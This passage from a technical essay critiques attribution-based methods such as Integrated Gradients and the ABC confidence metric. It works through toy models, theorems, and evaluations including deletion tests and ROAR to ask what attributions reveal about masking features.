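1. Compute the attribution Aⱼ of each feature xⱼ for the predicted label.
2. Turn the attributions into probabilities, P(xⱼ) = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
3. Generate S samples, resetting feature j to its baseline value with probability P(xⱼ).
4. Return the share of samples that keep the original label.

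The detector masked only features with positive attributions, but the sampling here uses absolute values, so it can also choose those with negative attributions. Unlike the detector, it also divides each attribution by the feature's value.

An example model computes the score F = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 5.5 from three features and outputs "yes" if F is above 0. The baseline is all zeros. For the input (1, 4, 2), F is 3.5, so the output is "yes".

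| Feature | Value | Attribution | Ratio | Probability | F with only this feature masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| x₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

If each sample masks exactly one feature, the answer changes only when that feature is x₂, so the confidence is 0.8 on average. If the algorithm decides on each feature separately, a sample can mask several features or none. The answer stays "yes" when the sample masks nothing, only x₁ or only x₃, which happens with probability 0.256 + 0.384 + 0.064, or about 0.70.

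The ratio gives an odd result here. x₂ has the largest attribution, and masking it has the largest effect, but the algorithm picks it only a fifth of the time because its value is also large. Choosing one feature in proportion to its attribution alone would pick x₂ with probability 4/9 and give a confidence of 0.56.

### Two gaps in the printed version

The ratio is undefined for a feature whose value is zero. With a black baseline, black pixels also have zero attribution, so the algorithm divides 0 by 0 for most of an MNIST image. One fix is to give these pixels a probability of zero. Another is to use the average slope along the path, which equals the ratio for other pixels and is also defined for black ones. The two fixes can give very different scores, because under the second, many samples would "mask" a pixel that is already black, keep the label and raise the confidence.

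The second gap is the number of features that change. The probabilities add up to 1, so drawing each feature separately changes one feature per sample on average. If many features have similar probabilities, about 37% of the samples change no features, and the confidence could hardly fall below 0.37 even if masking any single pixel changed the label.

One pixel is also a tiny part of a photograph. Jha and colleagues found low confidence for most images with adversarial patches, including a 2,500-pixel baseball patch. Resetting one of those pixels would rarely stop the patch from working, so their experiments probably masked many pixels per sample, using a rule that isn't in the algorithm.

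Later versions don't settle either point. Raj repeats the sampling step in his dissertation but leaves out the absolute values, so ratios of 3, 2 and −1 would give "probabilities" of 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric* (Fernandes, Raj and colleagues, 2020) reprints the original rule. Slides on the work of Jha and colleagues also use it, and add a sequential test that stops sampling once the results are lopsided enough. This saves time on clear cases, but the number of samples matters for borderline ones. With 100 independent samples, the estimate of a true conformance of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04.

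### Theorem 1 and the slope that isn't there

The division by xⱼ comes from a theorem. It says that the sensitivity of the score to feature j, near the input, is approximately Aⱼ/xⱼ. The proof uses a baseline of zero and starts from completeness. Since the attributions add up to the score minus a constant, any change in the score must equal the total change in the attributions. Jha and colleagues then change only xⱼ and conclude that the sensitivity is the slope of Aⱼ with respect to xⱼ. Because Aⱼ is xⱼ times an average slope, the product rule gives

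∂Aⱼ/∂xⱼ = Aⱼ/xⱼ + xⱼ × ∫₀¹ α × [∂²F/∂xⱼ² at the point αx] dα

They drop the second term, which leaves the ratio. They justify this by assuming that the linear part dominates the attribution, and they say Integrated Gradients makes the same assumption. Integrated Gradients doesn't assume this, because completeness also holds for strongly curved functions.

The dropped term can be as large as the one Jha and colleagues keep. For the saturating network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution is 1 and the ratio is 0.5, but the true slope is 0. The attribution is 1 for every x above 1, so its slope is also 0, and the dropped term must be −0.5. Jha and colleagues note that the ratio doesn't vanish when the gradient does, and they consider this an advantage. The ratio may well be useful, but it doesn't approximate local sensitivity, because it can be 0.5 where that sensitivity is 0.

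An earlier step of the proof also omits the changes that xⱼ can cause in other features' attributions. For F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), both attributions are 3, so the ratio for x₁ is 1.5, while the true slope is 3. The dropped term doesn't explain this gap, because the second derivative with respect to x₁ is zero here. The missing 1.5 is the rate at which x₂'s attribution grows with x₁.

In the public reviews of the paper by Jha and colleagues, one reviewer called the theorem "suspicious" for much the same reason. A main advantage of Integrated Gradients is that it can give a high attribution to a feature whose local slope is zero, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that equates attribution with local slope. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted the rest of the derivation but still doubted that they could drop the second derivative.

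The reviewer also thought the method didn't need the theorem, because people will accept that changing unimportant features is unlikely to change the output as long as the method of scoring importance is good. This seems right about the sampling in general, since the algorithm measures conformance by running the network rather than predicting it from the theorem. But the theorem was the reason for dividing by the feature's value, and without it that step looks like a mistake. Local sensitivity matters for small changes, but masking moves a feature all the way to its baseline. In the saturating network, masking x lowers the output by 1, which equals x's attribution.

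### Unfamiliar images

Jha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and then tested it on pictures of clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset and letters from the notMNIST dataset. The network can only output a digit, so a useful confidence score should be low on both datasets.

| Images | Share with confidence above 0.85 |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70% |
| notMNIST letters | 26% |
| FashionMNIST clothes | 19% |

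The scores differ clearly between the datasets, but they overlap. Rejecting every input that scores 0.85 or lower would exclude 30% of ordinary digits and still accept about a fifth of the clothes.

The scores also don't look like probabilities of being right. If they were calibrated, their average would match the network's accuracy, which is usually about 99% on MNIST even for simple networks. But if 30% of the scores are at most 0.85, the average cannot exceed 0.955. Uncalibrated scores can still be useful for ranking predictions, and Jha and colleagues describe theirs as a conservative estimate. They also found that confidence fell along with accuracy as they rotated the digits from 0 to 50 degrees.

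They computed the metric with three attribution methods. On the unfamiliar images, DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, which did better than plain gradients. The baseline may partly explain the difference, since the standard version of DeepSHAP averages over several reference inputs, as the reviewer pointed out, and can therefore assign credit to black pixels. As with the detector, the comparison lacks a control with randomly chosen pixels, so we can't tell how much of the separation comes from using attributions.

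### Against calibrated scores

The obvious alternative is Platt scaling, which uses held-out images to fit a simple function that turns logits into calibrated probabilities. Jha and colleagues compared the two methods on digits rotated by 50 degrees, but only by plotting the distribution of scores.

The reviewer who doubted the theorem was not convinced that the ABC metric did better than Platt scaling, because Platt scaling also seemed to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and most people who train a network already have the held-out data it needs. The reviewer suggested combining the two scores. The reviewer had earlier asked for the AUC for detecting misclassified inputs, or for the gain in accuracy from abstaining on the least confident cases. Either would have been a much better test than comparing distributions, since a score can be low on rotated digits in general without separating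 the ones the network got wrong from the ones it got right.

A second reviewer questioned whether attributions are concentrated enough to guide the sampling. They are on MNIST, because most pixels are black, but the attribution maps the reviewer had seen for ImageNet photographs did not look sparse. According to the slides on the work of Jha and colleagues, the significant attributions are in the top 1% of features, which is still about 1,500 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels.

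The same reviewer warned that an attacker who knows about the metric could design adversarial images that score highly on it. Jha and colleagues accept that attacks on attributions are possible, but argue that fooling the network and its confidence score together is harder than fooling the network alone. This is plausible, though they did not test it.

### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, covering autonomous systems with machine learning components. They consider the ABC metric as a possible guard, a check that could trigger a fallback such as stopping a vehicle.

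They see practical advantages, above all that the metric needs no new calibration when somebody retrains the network. But they say that if the attributions accurately represent each feature's contribution, "which would need to be justified", the metric is a conservative estimate of the conformance one would get by changing every feature with equal probability.

The condition is reasonable but not sufficient. In the three-feature model above, the attributions are exactly right, because masking a feature lowers the score by its attribution whatever else is masked. Masking one feature at random leaves the answer unchanged two times out of three, a conformance of 0.67. The ABC metric gives 0.8, which is overconfident when it should be a conservative estimate of conformance. Sampling by attribution, which gave 0.56, would have been conservative. A safety case would therefore have to justify the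 sampling rule as well as the attributions.

Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that the metric would catch every unfamiliar input. Such an input may lie in a stable region, where masking a few features changes nothing, or it may get the same label as the baseline. For example, if a network classifies an all-black image as a "1", an unfamiliar image that it also classifies as a "1" may keep that label however many pixels turn black. They conclude that a system would probably need a separate guard to check its environment.

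They are more optimistic about comparing scores between networks, because the scores are probabilities. But a score of 0.9 means that the network keeps the same label for 90% of the samples, not that the label has a 90% chance of being right. This percentage depends on the network, the baseline and the amount of masking.

### Later tests

Fernandes and colleagues applied the metric to deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. They trained a face recognition network on the first 80% of the genuine faces in each dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on deepfakes. They set the threshold at 0.94, and the genuine faces shown in their paper score between 0.95 and 1.

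This is weak support. Several of the researchers had worked on the original metric, and one of their datasets used only ten original videos and ten donor videos. The genuine test faces also seem to come from the same videos as the training faces. If so, they would be nearly identical to images the network was trained on, and high confidence on them would be unsurprising.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the ABC metric itself. The closest later measure is probably the stability estimate of Jin and colleagues, but they use it to judge an explanation rather than whether a prediction is right.

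*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) was a large test of the broader idea that a label which survives small changes is more likely to be correct. It changed each image in six mild ways: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Its score combines the share of changes that keep the label with the average shift in the network's confidence. Over 201 evaluations, this score was worse than the plain softmax probability at spotting errors on clean images in every family of models. For one group of networks, its AUC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

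Their explanation applies to masking too. For the label to change, the logits must move far enough to close the winning label's lead, γ. If Δ is the list of changes in the logits, this requires

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Since the original output already contains the lead, conformance can add something only if, among predictions with the same lead, the logits move more for wrong ones than for right ones. On clean images they hardly did. At a fixed lead, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

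The inequality can also be used to establish stability with less computation. Kalita and Singh measure how far the changes move the logits on a set of unlabelled images, and find a value of √2 × ‖Δ‖ that few of those images exceed. A new prediction passes if its lead is larger than this value, without running the network again. If the new images resemble the old ones, the chance that a prediction passes and still changes label stays below a level chosen in advance, as it did in all 84 runs. Unlike the ABC metric, this method requires extra images.

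Stability was more useful where the softmax probability was misleading. On images that attackers had altered with PGD by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83. The softmax probability had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the network tended to be more confident about the attacked images. The score also did better than the lead on images with added noise, but not on images with other kinds of distortion. An attacker who took the score into account could evade it, although far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

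This fits the ABC metric's better results on adversarial and unfamiliar images, and gives little reason to prefer it to the softmax probability for everyday mistakes. But masking the features with the highest attributions alters an image more than a slight rotation does, so it might reveal errors that mild changes miss. Kalita and Singh also found the kind of stable region that worried Bloomfield and colleagues. Networks trained on retinal scans made many wrong predictions that stayed the same under all the mild changes, partly because the mix of diagnoses differed between the training and test images.

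## What an attribution implies about changing a feature

The detector and the confidence metric both use attributions to decide which features to mask. That makes sense only if we can use a feature's attribution to predict what the model will do when the feature changes. For some models, the attribution is exactly the effect of masking, but for others the two differ in size and even in sign.

### Small interventions along a path

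Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients with axioms about dividing credit, but the method also has a causal interpretation, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, spell out. Take a point z on the straight line from the baseline to the input, and let z⁺ be the same point with feature i increased by a small amount ε. The slope of the score with respect to feature i is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

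[F(z⁺) − F(z)] / ε

The numerator is the effect of a small intervention. Integrated Gradients takes this effect per unit of change, averages it along the line, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which researchers train a second model to read information from a network's internal values. In one of their examples, a neuron holds the exact sum of two inputs. A probe finds the sum there, but the network never uses it because the neuron's output weight is 0. Integrated Gradients would give that neuron an attribution of zero.

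So an attribution does summarize causal effects in the model. But these are the effects of tiny changes, and almost all of them take place at inputs other than the one we want to explain. Masking is a single large change at the input itself. Define the masking effect of feature i as the output at x minus the output with feature i masked. It equals the same distance, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, multiplied by a different average of the same slope:

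- For the attribution, the average covers the points where all features move together from the baseline to the input.
- For the masking effect, it covers the points where feature i moves alone and the others already have their input values.

In an additive model, which is a sum of functions of one feature each, the path makes no difference, so each feature's attribution equals the effect of masking it. For F = x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 4 and 3. Masking x₁ lowers the output from 7 to 3, and masking x₂ lowers it from 7 to 4. Because these effects add up, masking several features at once lowers the output by the sum of their attributions.

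### When features interact

When features interact, the attribution and the masking effect can differ, as they did for the product x₁x₂. Here are four models at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The third column gives the rise in output when x₁ is the only feature switched on.

| Model | Attribution of x₁ | Effect of adding x₁ to the baseline | Masking effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
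| x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The third model outputs 1 if either feature is present, like the classifier that accepts a dog's head or a dog's tail. The slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 along the line and averages 0.5, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0.5, as does x₂ by symmetry. But masking either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. So an attribution of 0.5 is compatible with a masking effect of 1, 0.5 or 0.

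In the last model, x₁ gets zero attribution. The output's slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is positive on the first half of the line and negative on the second, and the halves cancel. But masking x₁ changes the output from −1 to 0. The sensitivity axiom guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution, but a feature with zero attribution can still affect the output. Algorithm 1 masks only features with positive attributions, so such a feature never enters the causal neighbourhood.

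Exact cancellation is probably rare, but near-cancellation is just as misleading. For x₁ − 1.9x₁x₂, the attribution of x₁ is 0.05, which suggests that x₁ raises the output slightly, but masking x₁ raises the output by 0.9. The gradient also changed sign along the path for the "not bad" review, where the monotonicity theorem did not hold.

In all four rows, the attribution lies halfway between the effect of adding the feature and the effect of removing it. This holds for any model of two features whose only interaction is a multiple of x₁x₂. The attribution therefore averages the results of a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity, and a reader can't recover either result from the average alone.

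With more features, a feature's attribution can differ greatly from the effect of changing that feature alone. Suppose a model multiplies ten features, all equal to 1. Each gets an attribution of 0.1, but masking any one of them reduces the output from 1 to 0. If the model instead outputs 1 whenever any of them is present, using the formula 1 − (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − x₁₀), each feature still gets 0.1, but masking any nine of them leaves the output at 1.

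The gap between an attribution and a masking effect does have a limit. Suppose that changing any other feature by one unit changes the slope for feature i by at most K. Then the gap is at most

½ × K × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| × Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

where the sum covers all the other features. For x₁x₂ the limit is 0.5, which is the actual gap. For a photograph, the sum runs over tens of thousands of pixels, so the limit is useful only if the interactions are extremely weak.

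### Equal attributions, different roles

Even when an attribution predicts the masking effect perfectly, it shows little about how the model computes its output. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds four numbers. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one neuron computes 3 + 4 = 7, another computes 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. With a baseline of zero, both neurons get an attribution of 7, and setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 7. These equal attributions don't show that one neuron depends on the first two numbers and the other on the last two.

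They don't regard this as a flaw in Integrated Gradients, and masking can't distinguish the neurons either. The limitation comes from describing a neuron with a single number. Their method runs the network on a second input, copies one neuron's value from that run into the first, and compares the result with what a hypothesis predicts. If the second input is (6, 2, 1, 1), the first neuron's value is 8, and copying it gives an output of 8 + 7 = 15, as expected if the neuron carries only the sum of the first two numbers. Copying the second neuron's value, 2, would instead give 7 + 2 = 9.

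### Averaging over other inputs

A feature's attribution depends on the values of the features around it. *Neural Network Attributions* treats this as a bias and proposes the average causal effect instead. To compute it for a feature xᵢ with the value a, we set xᵢ to a, average the model's output over the other features' values in the data, and subtract a reference level:

average output with xᵢ set to a − average output over all values of xᵢ

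The second term assumes that someone is equally likely to set xᵢ to any value in its range. If xᵢ has a meaningful reference value, such as 0, a user can replace this term with the average output at that value.

The paper motivates this with F = x₁x₂ and a baseline of (2, 2). At the input (3, 5), Integrated Gradients attributes 3.5 to x₁ and 7.5 to x₂. At (3, 100), it attributes 51 to x₁ and 245 to x₂. The paper calls this misleading because x₁ has the same value in both inputs. But if the question is about these particular inputs, giving x₁ the same attribution both times would be more misleading, because setting x₁ back to 2 lowers the output by 5 at the first input and by 100 at the second.

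The average causal effect averages over a population of inputs, and it can also hide redundancy. Suppose x₂ is 0 or 1 equally often, and take x₁ = 0 as the reference. The average effect of setting x₁ to 1 is then 0.5 for both x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. At (1, 1), however, masking x₁ lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. Neither the average causal effect nor Integrated Gradients reveals this difference.

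In one of the paper's experiments, only the first three values of a long sequence determined its label. A small recurrent network, which reads its input one value at a time, learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated Gradients gave the third value an attribution of 0.2, while the average causal effect gave it 0. The researchers then replaced each of the three values with random numbers in a million test sequences. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 labels, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

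They explain the attribution of 0.2 by correlations between the inputs. The sensitivity axiom rules that out as the whole explanation. Unless there was a numerical error, the score must have depended on the third value somewhere along the path, even though replacing that value never changed a label. The average causal effect also gave the second value more weight than the first, 0.72 against 0.48, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many labels.

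### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an applicant wants to know whether slightly higher savings would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions may be no help in answering questions like this.

They treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, here that the score rises near the applicant's savings (H₁) or that it falls (H₀). A test is any rule that looks at the attributions and concludes H₁ with some probability. They judge it by two numbers:

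- Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the axiom of that name, is the lowest probability of concluding H₁ among all models for which H₁ is true.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of concluding H₀ among all models for which H₀ is true.

A perfect test would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "H₁" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, no test can do better:

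sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both have these properties. The argument also requires a baseline outside the small region that the question is about, and a class of models that can behave one way in that region and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, since a piecewise linear function with a few pieces is enough.

The proof constructs two models that the attributions can't tell apart:

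1. Choose one function of savings that rises near the applicant's value and another that falls there. Neither depends on any other feature.
2. Away from that value, bend the functions until they have the same output at the baseline and the same output at the applicant's value.
3. Savings then receives the whole change in output from both models, and every other feature receives zero. The attributions are identical.
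4. The test sees the same attributions, so it concludes H₁ with the same probability, q, for both models. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

Two small ReLU networks show how this works. With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, let

g₁(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and g₀(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1)

Both g₀ and g₁ output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so x gets an attribution of 1 in both. But g₁ stays at 0 until x = 1 and then rises, while g₀ rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. Increasing x from 2 to 2.1 therefore raises the output of g₁ to 1.1 and lowers that of g₀ to 0.9. An applicant whose savings had an attribution of 1 could not tell from that alone whether saving more would raise or lower their score.

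The plain gradient at x = 2 gives the right answer, 1 for g₁ and −1 for g₀. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can succeed where complete and linear methods fail, if the neighbourhood in question is small enough. This reverses the usual argument for Integrated Gradients, which is that summing gradients along a path avoids the problem of saturation. That sum also includes slopes that are irrelevant to small changes at the input.

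They applied the theorem to describing local behaviour and to two practical tasks, which were finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature and advising people how to change a decision. In their experiments on eight datasets, Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based methods also often did little better than random guessing on trained networks.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on suitable inputs. For g₁ and g₀, one extra run at x = 2.1 is enough. Questions about a whole neighbourhood need many random samples, and a reliable answer can take about 20,000 runs. Integrated Gradients usually needs only a few hundred gradients, but the extra runs provide an answer to the question that was asked.

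### Does the theorem apply to masking?

A defender of the 2019 method could reply that the theorem concerns small changes near the input, whereas masking moves a feature to its baseline value. This is a good reply to the proof, which relies on single-feature models, where the attribution always equals the effect of masking. In both g₁ and g₀, masking x lowers the output from 1 to 0, a drop equal to the attribution of 1.

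But a similar argument applies to masking when features interact. At (1, 1), masking x₁ lowers the output of x₁x₂ by 1 but leaves the output of x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ unchanged. Both models give attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, so any test that uses these attributions to predict which effect masking would have must treat the models alike. Its sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1. The reply therefore defends Integrated Gradients only for models whose interactions are weak or of a known kind.

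The theorem may also matter less in practice because it describes the worst case. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in a large class, and training may rarely produce the models on which attributions do worst. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a setting in which attributions have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. We need experiments to find out how well attributions predict the effects of removing things from trained networks, and two from October 2026 are fairly encouraging.

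*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a hint changes the reasoning of two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged ethical dilemmas with or without a hint that the author of the story was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small module that edits a model's internal values at each word or word fragment, so that its predictions without the hint match those with it more closely, or the reverse. They used Integrated Gradients, with no edits as the baseline, to divide the improvement in the match among the edits. Then they removed single edits, leaving the others in place, and measured how much the match got worse.

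For each response, they compared the attributions and removal effects of ten edits, five with the largest attributions and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Using only the size of each edit gave 0.36 and 0.53. So the attributions contained information about the effects of removal, though edit size, a much simpler measure, provided some of it. Including random edits probably also raised the correlations above what they would be among the top edits alone.

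In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested attributions on an artificial network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 classes of connection between types of neuron, few enough to intervene on each one separately. In the main test, the intervention replaced the signal through a connection with its average over other films. A fast method that uses a single gradient had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the effects of these interventions when it measured contributions relative to that average, but only 0.126 when it measured them relative to zero. Integrated Gradients also agreed better with the interventions when its path matched them, though the improvement was smaller.

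The mismatch did much less harm when the task was to pick out the most influential connections. The AUC was 0.970 with matching reference values and 0.933 without. These results support Jha and colleagues' decision to use the same baseline for attribution and masking, although neither experiment involved pixels. They also suggest that a list of top features may be more trustworthy than its order.

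### Causes in the world

A perfect account of what a model does with its inputs could still mislead someone who wants to learn about a disease. Suppose a forehead thermometer shows a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the warmth of the room. A model that subtracts the error from the reading would be very good at detecting fever. Integrated Gradients would correctly give the warmth of the room a negative attribution, because masking it changes the output. But the warmth of the room is unrelated to whether the patient is ill, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Integrated Gradients among many methods that give importance to suppressors and treats this as a defect, but it is a defect only if one reads the attributions as facts about fever.

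Correlated features cause a different problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by their overall importance. If two features carry much the same information, retraining a model with another random seed can make it rely on the other one. A fixed ranking must therefore either be wrong about some models or leave the pair tied. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. The result matters to anyone who uses one model's attributions to learn about the data, but it doesn't limit how accurately attributions can describe a single trained network.

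*Causal Integrated Gradients*, published in October 2026, is explicitly about causes in the world. It requires a graph of which features cause which, and passes credit from effects back to their causes. Suppose a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) has activity x₁, and each unit of x₁ raises a gene's activity, x₂, by 2. A network's output equals x₂. At the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the transcription factor and 3 to the gene, because the output is computed from x₂ alone. The causal version gives 2 to the transcription factor and 1 to the gene, because x₁ accounts for 2 of the 3 units of gene activity.

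In general, the method fits a function sⱼ that predicts each feature j from its direct causes, and calls the unexplained part rⱼ. The attribution of feature i is then

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × (drᵢ/dα) dα + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ × ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

where the sum covers the features that i directly causes. The first term is the feature's direct effect, without the part that its own causes explain. The second is its indirect effect through the features it influences. The paper describes this as routing the path along the causal graph, but the gradients still come from points on the usual straight line. What changes is who gets the credit for each feature's movement.

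In the example, setting x₁ to 0 in the network's input does not change its output. But if a biologist blocked the transcription factor in the cell, the gene's activity would fall from 3 to 1, and the network's output would fall with it. The attribution of 2 matches the effect of this second intervention.

The researchers compared the method's rankings with the effects of such interventions in simulated data with known causal rules. For features with no causes of their own, the rank correlation was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values, an older method that also uses a graph, came close but took far longer. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did considerably worse, which is unsurprising because it doesn't use the graph.

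In simulated cells, the causal method was the best at finding the transcription factors that drove development. The last test used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein involved in the immune response. For this test, the researchers had only an approximate graph and an approximate list of right answers. Compared with ordinary Integrated Gradients, the causal method again ranked the relevant transcription factors higher, but it gave lower ranks to the genes whose activity had changed most. This is expected, because the method moves credit upstream.

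Adding false links to the graph did little harm, but removing or reversing true ones made the rankings worse. If a cause of several features is missing from the data, the method wrongly counts its influence as a direct effect of those features.

The researchers say their method is "not meant for debugging a model's idiosyncratic behavior". In the one-gene example, a programmer looking for the input the network uses would find the transcription factor at the top of the list, although the network ignores it.

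## Testing attributions by removing features

The deletion tests that compared baselines earlier measure how fast the output falls as a program removes features in order of attribution, highest first. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3, 2 and 1. Removing the features in that order lowers the output from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0. The usual score is the average height of the curve through these points, and lower is better. The first order scores 2.33 and the second 3.67.

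Algorithm 1, the 2019 masking procedure, is similar to a deletion test. Both mask a growing share of the top-ranked pixels, but Algorithm 1 stops when the label changes, regardless of how far the score has fallen.

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a deletion test on 2,000 ImageNet images, and Integrated Gradients did poorly. They also masked random groups of pixels and compared the change in output with the sum of the group's attributions. In a model without interactions, the two would match exactly. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had a lower correlation than several other methods. Interactions between pixels could explain this, but so could the way networks react to masked images.

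### Lost information or a strange image

A photograph with scattered black or grey pixels is out of distribution for a network trained on ordinary photographs. If the output falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding to the replacement pixels themselves. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) raises this objection to deletion tests in general.

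Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the first network must have failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

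The same objection applies to the causal neighbourhood. Jha and colleagues masked only 0.4% of each photograph, a much smaller change, but even that changed the labels of a third of ordinary images. Blackening the pixels certainly changed those labels. It is less clear that the network had relied on what the pixels showed, because the black dots may themselves have caused the new label. A detector can still work as long as adversarial labels change more often than ordinary ones, but the hypothesis that a few pixels produce the wrong label needs better evidence.

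### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two explanations:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
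4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so it should no longer make errors just because those pixels are unfamiliar. A good ranking puts the most informative pixels first, so lower accuracy after their removal indicates a better ranking. For comparison, the researchers also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the image without using a network.

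They used ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). For Integrated Gradients they used a black baseline and 25 steps. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random pixels | Sobel filter | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 66.65% | 38.12% | 44.33% | 60.30% |
| Food 101 | 84.54% | 68.37% | 69.58% | 80.87% |
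| ImageNet | 76.68% | 63.53% | 65.94% | 68.20% |

Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on all three datasets and at every level of removal. On Birdsnap, a new network trained on only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients had ranked lowest lost only about six percentage points of accuracy. Plain gradients also did no better than random removal, though both methods had seemed to work when the network was not retrained.

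The sign of the attributions may be part of the problem, because a ranking from highest to lowest puts strongly negative attributions last, even though those pixels also affect the score. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, so that only their size counted, the rankings became slightly better than random.

A further step made a much bigger difference. They added random noise to each image 15 times, squared the attributions from each noisy copy, and averaged the squares. Removing 90% of the pixels by this ranking lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.41%. Averaging without squaring gave 69.77%, which is worse than Integrated Gradients alone.

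Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy did not fall until they had removed the 70% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. They concluded that Integrated Gradients does not identify the features that contribute to the prediction. That conclusion doesn't follow from the result, though if true it would be a serious problem for a detector that masks the top-ranked pixels.

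### A new network may use other pixels

ROAR retrains after removing pixels, so it measures how well a new network can do with the pixels that remain, whereas a deletion test measures how the original network responds to the removal. If neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, the original network could depend heavily on every pixel that ROAR removes, and the new one could still learn to do without them.

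Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, and that redundancy can hide a feature's importance until all its substitutes are gone. They defend retraining with a simulation in which they knew which features were informative. Each example had 16 features. Four carried a faint signal of the label, and all 16 contained the same random noise in different amounts. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as it would if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

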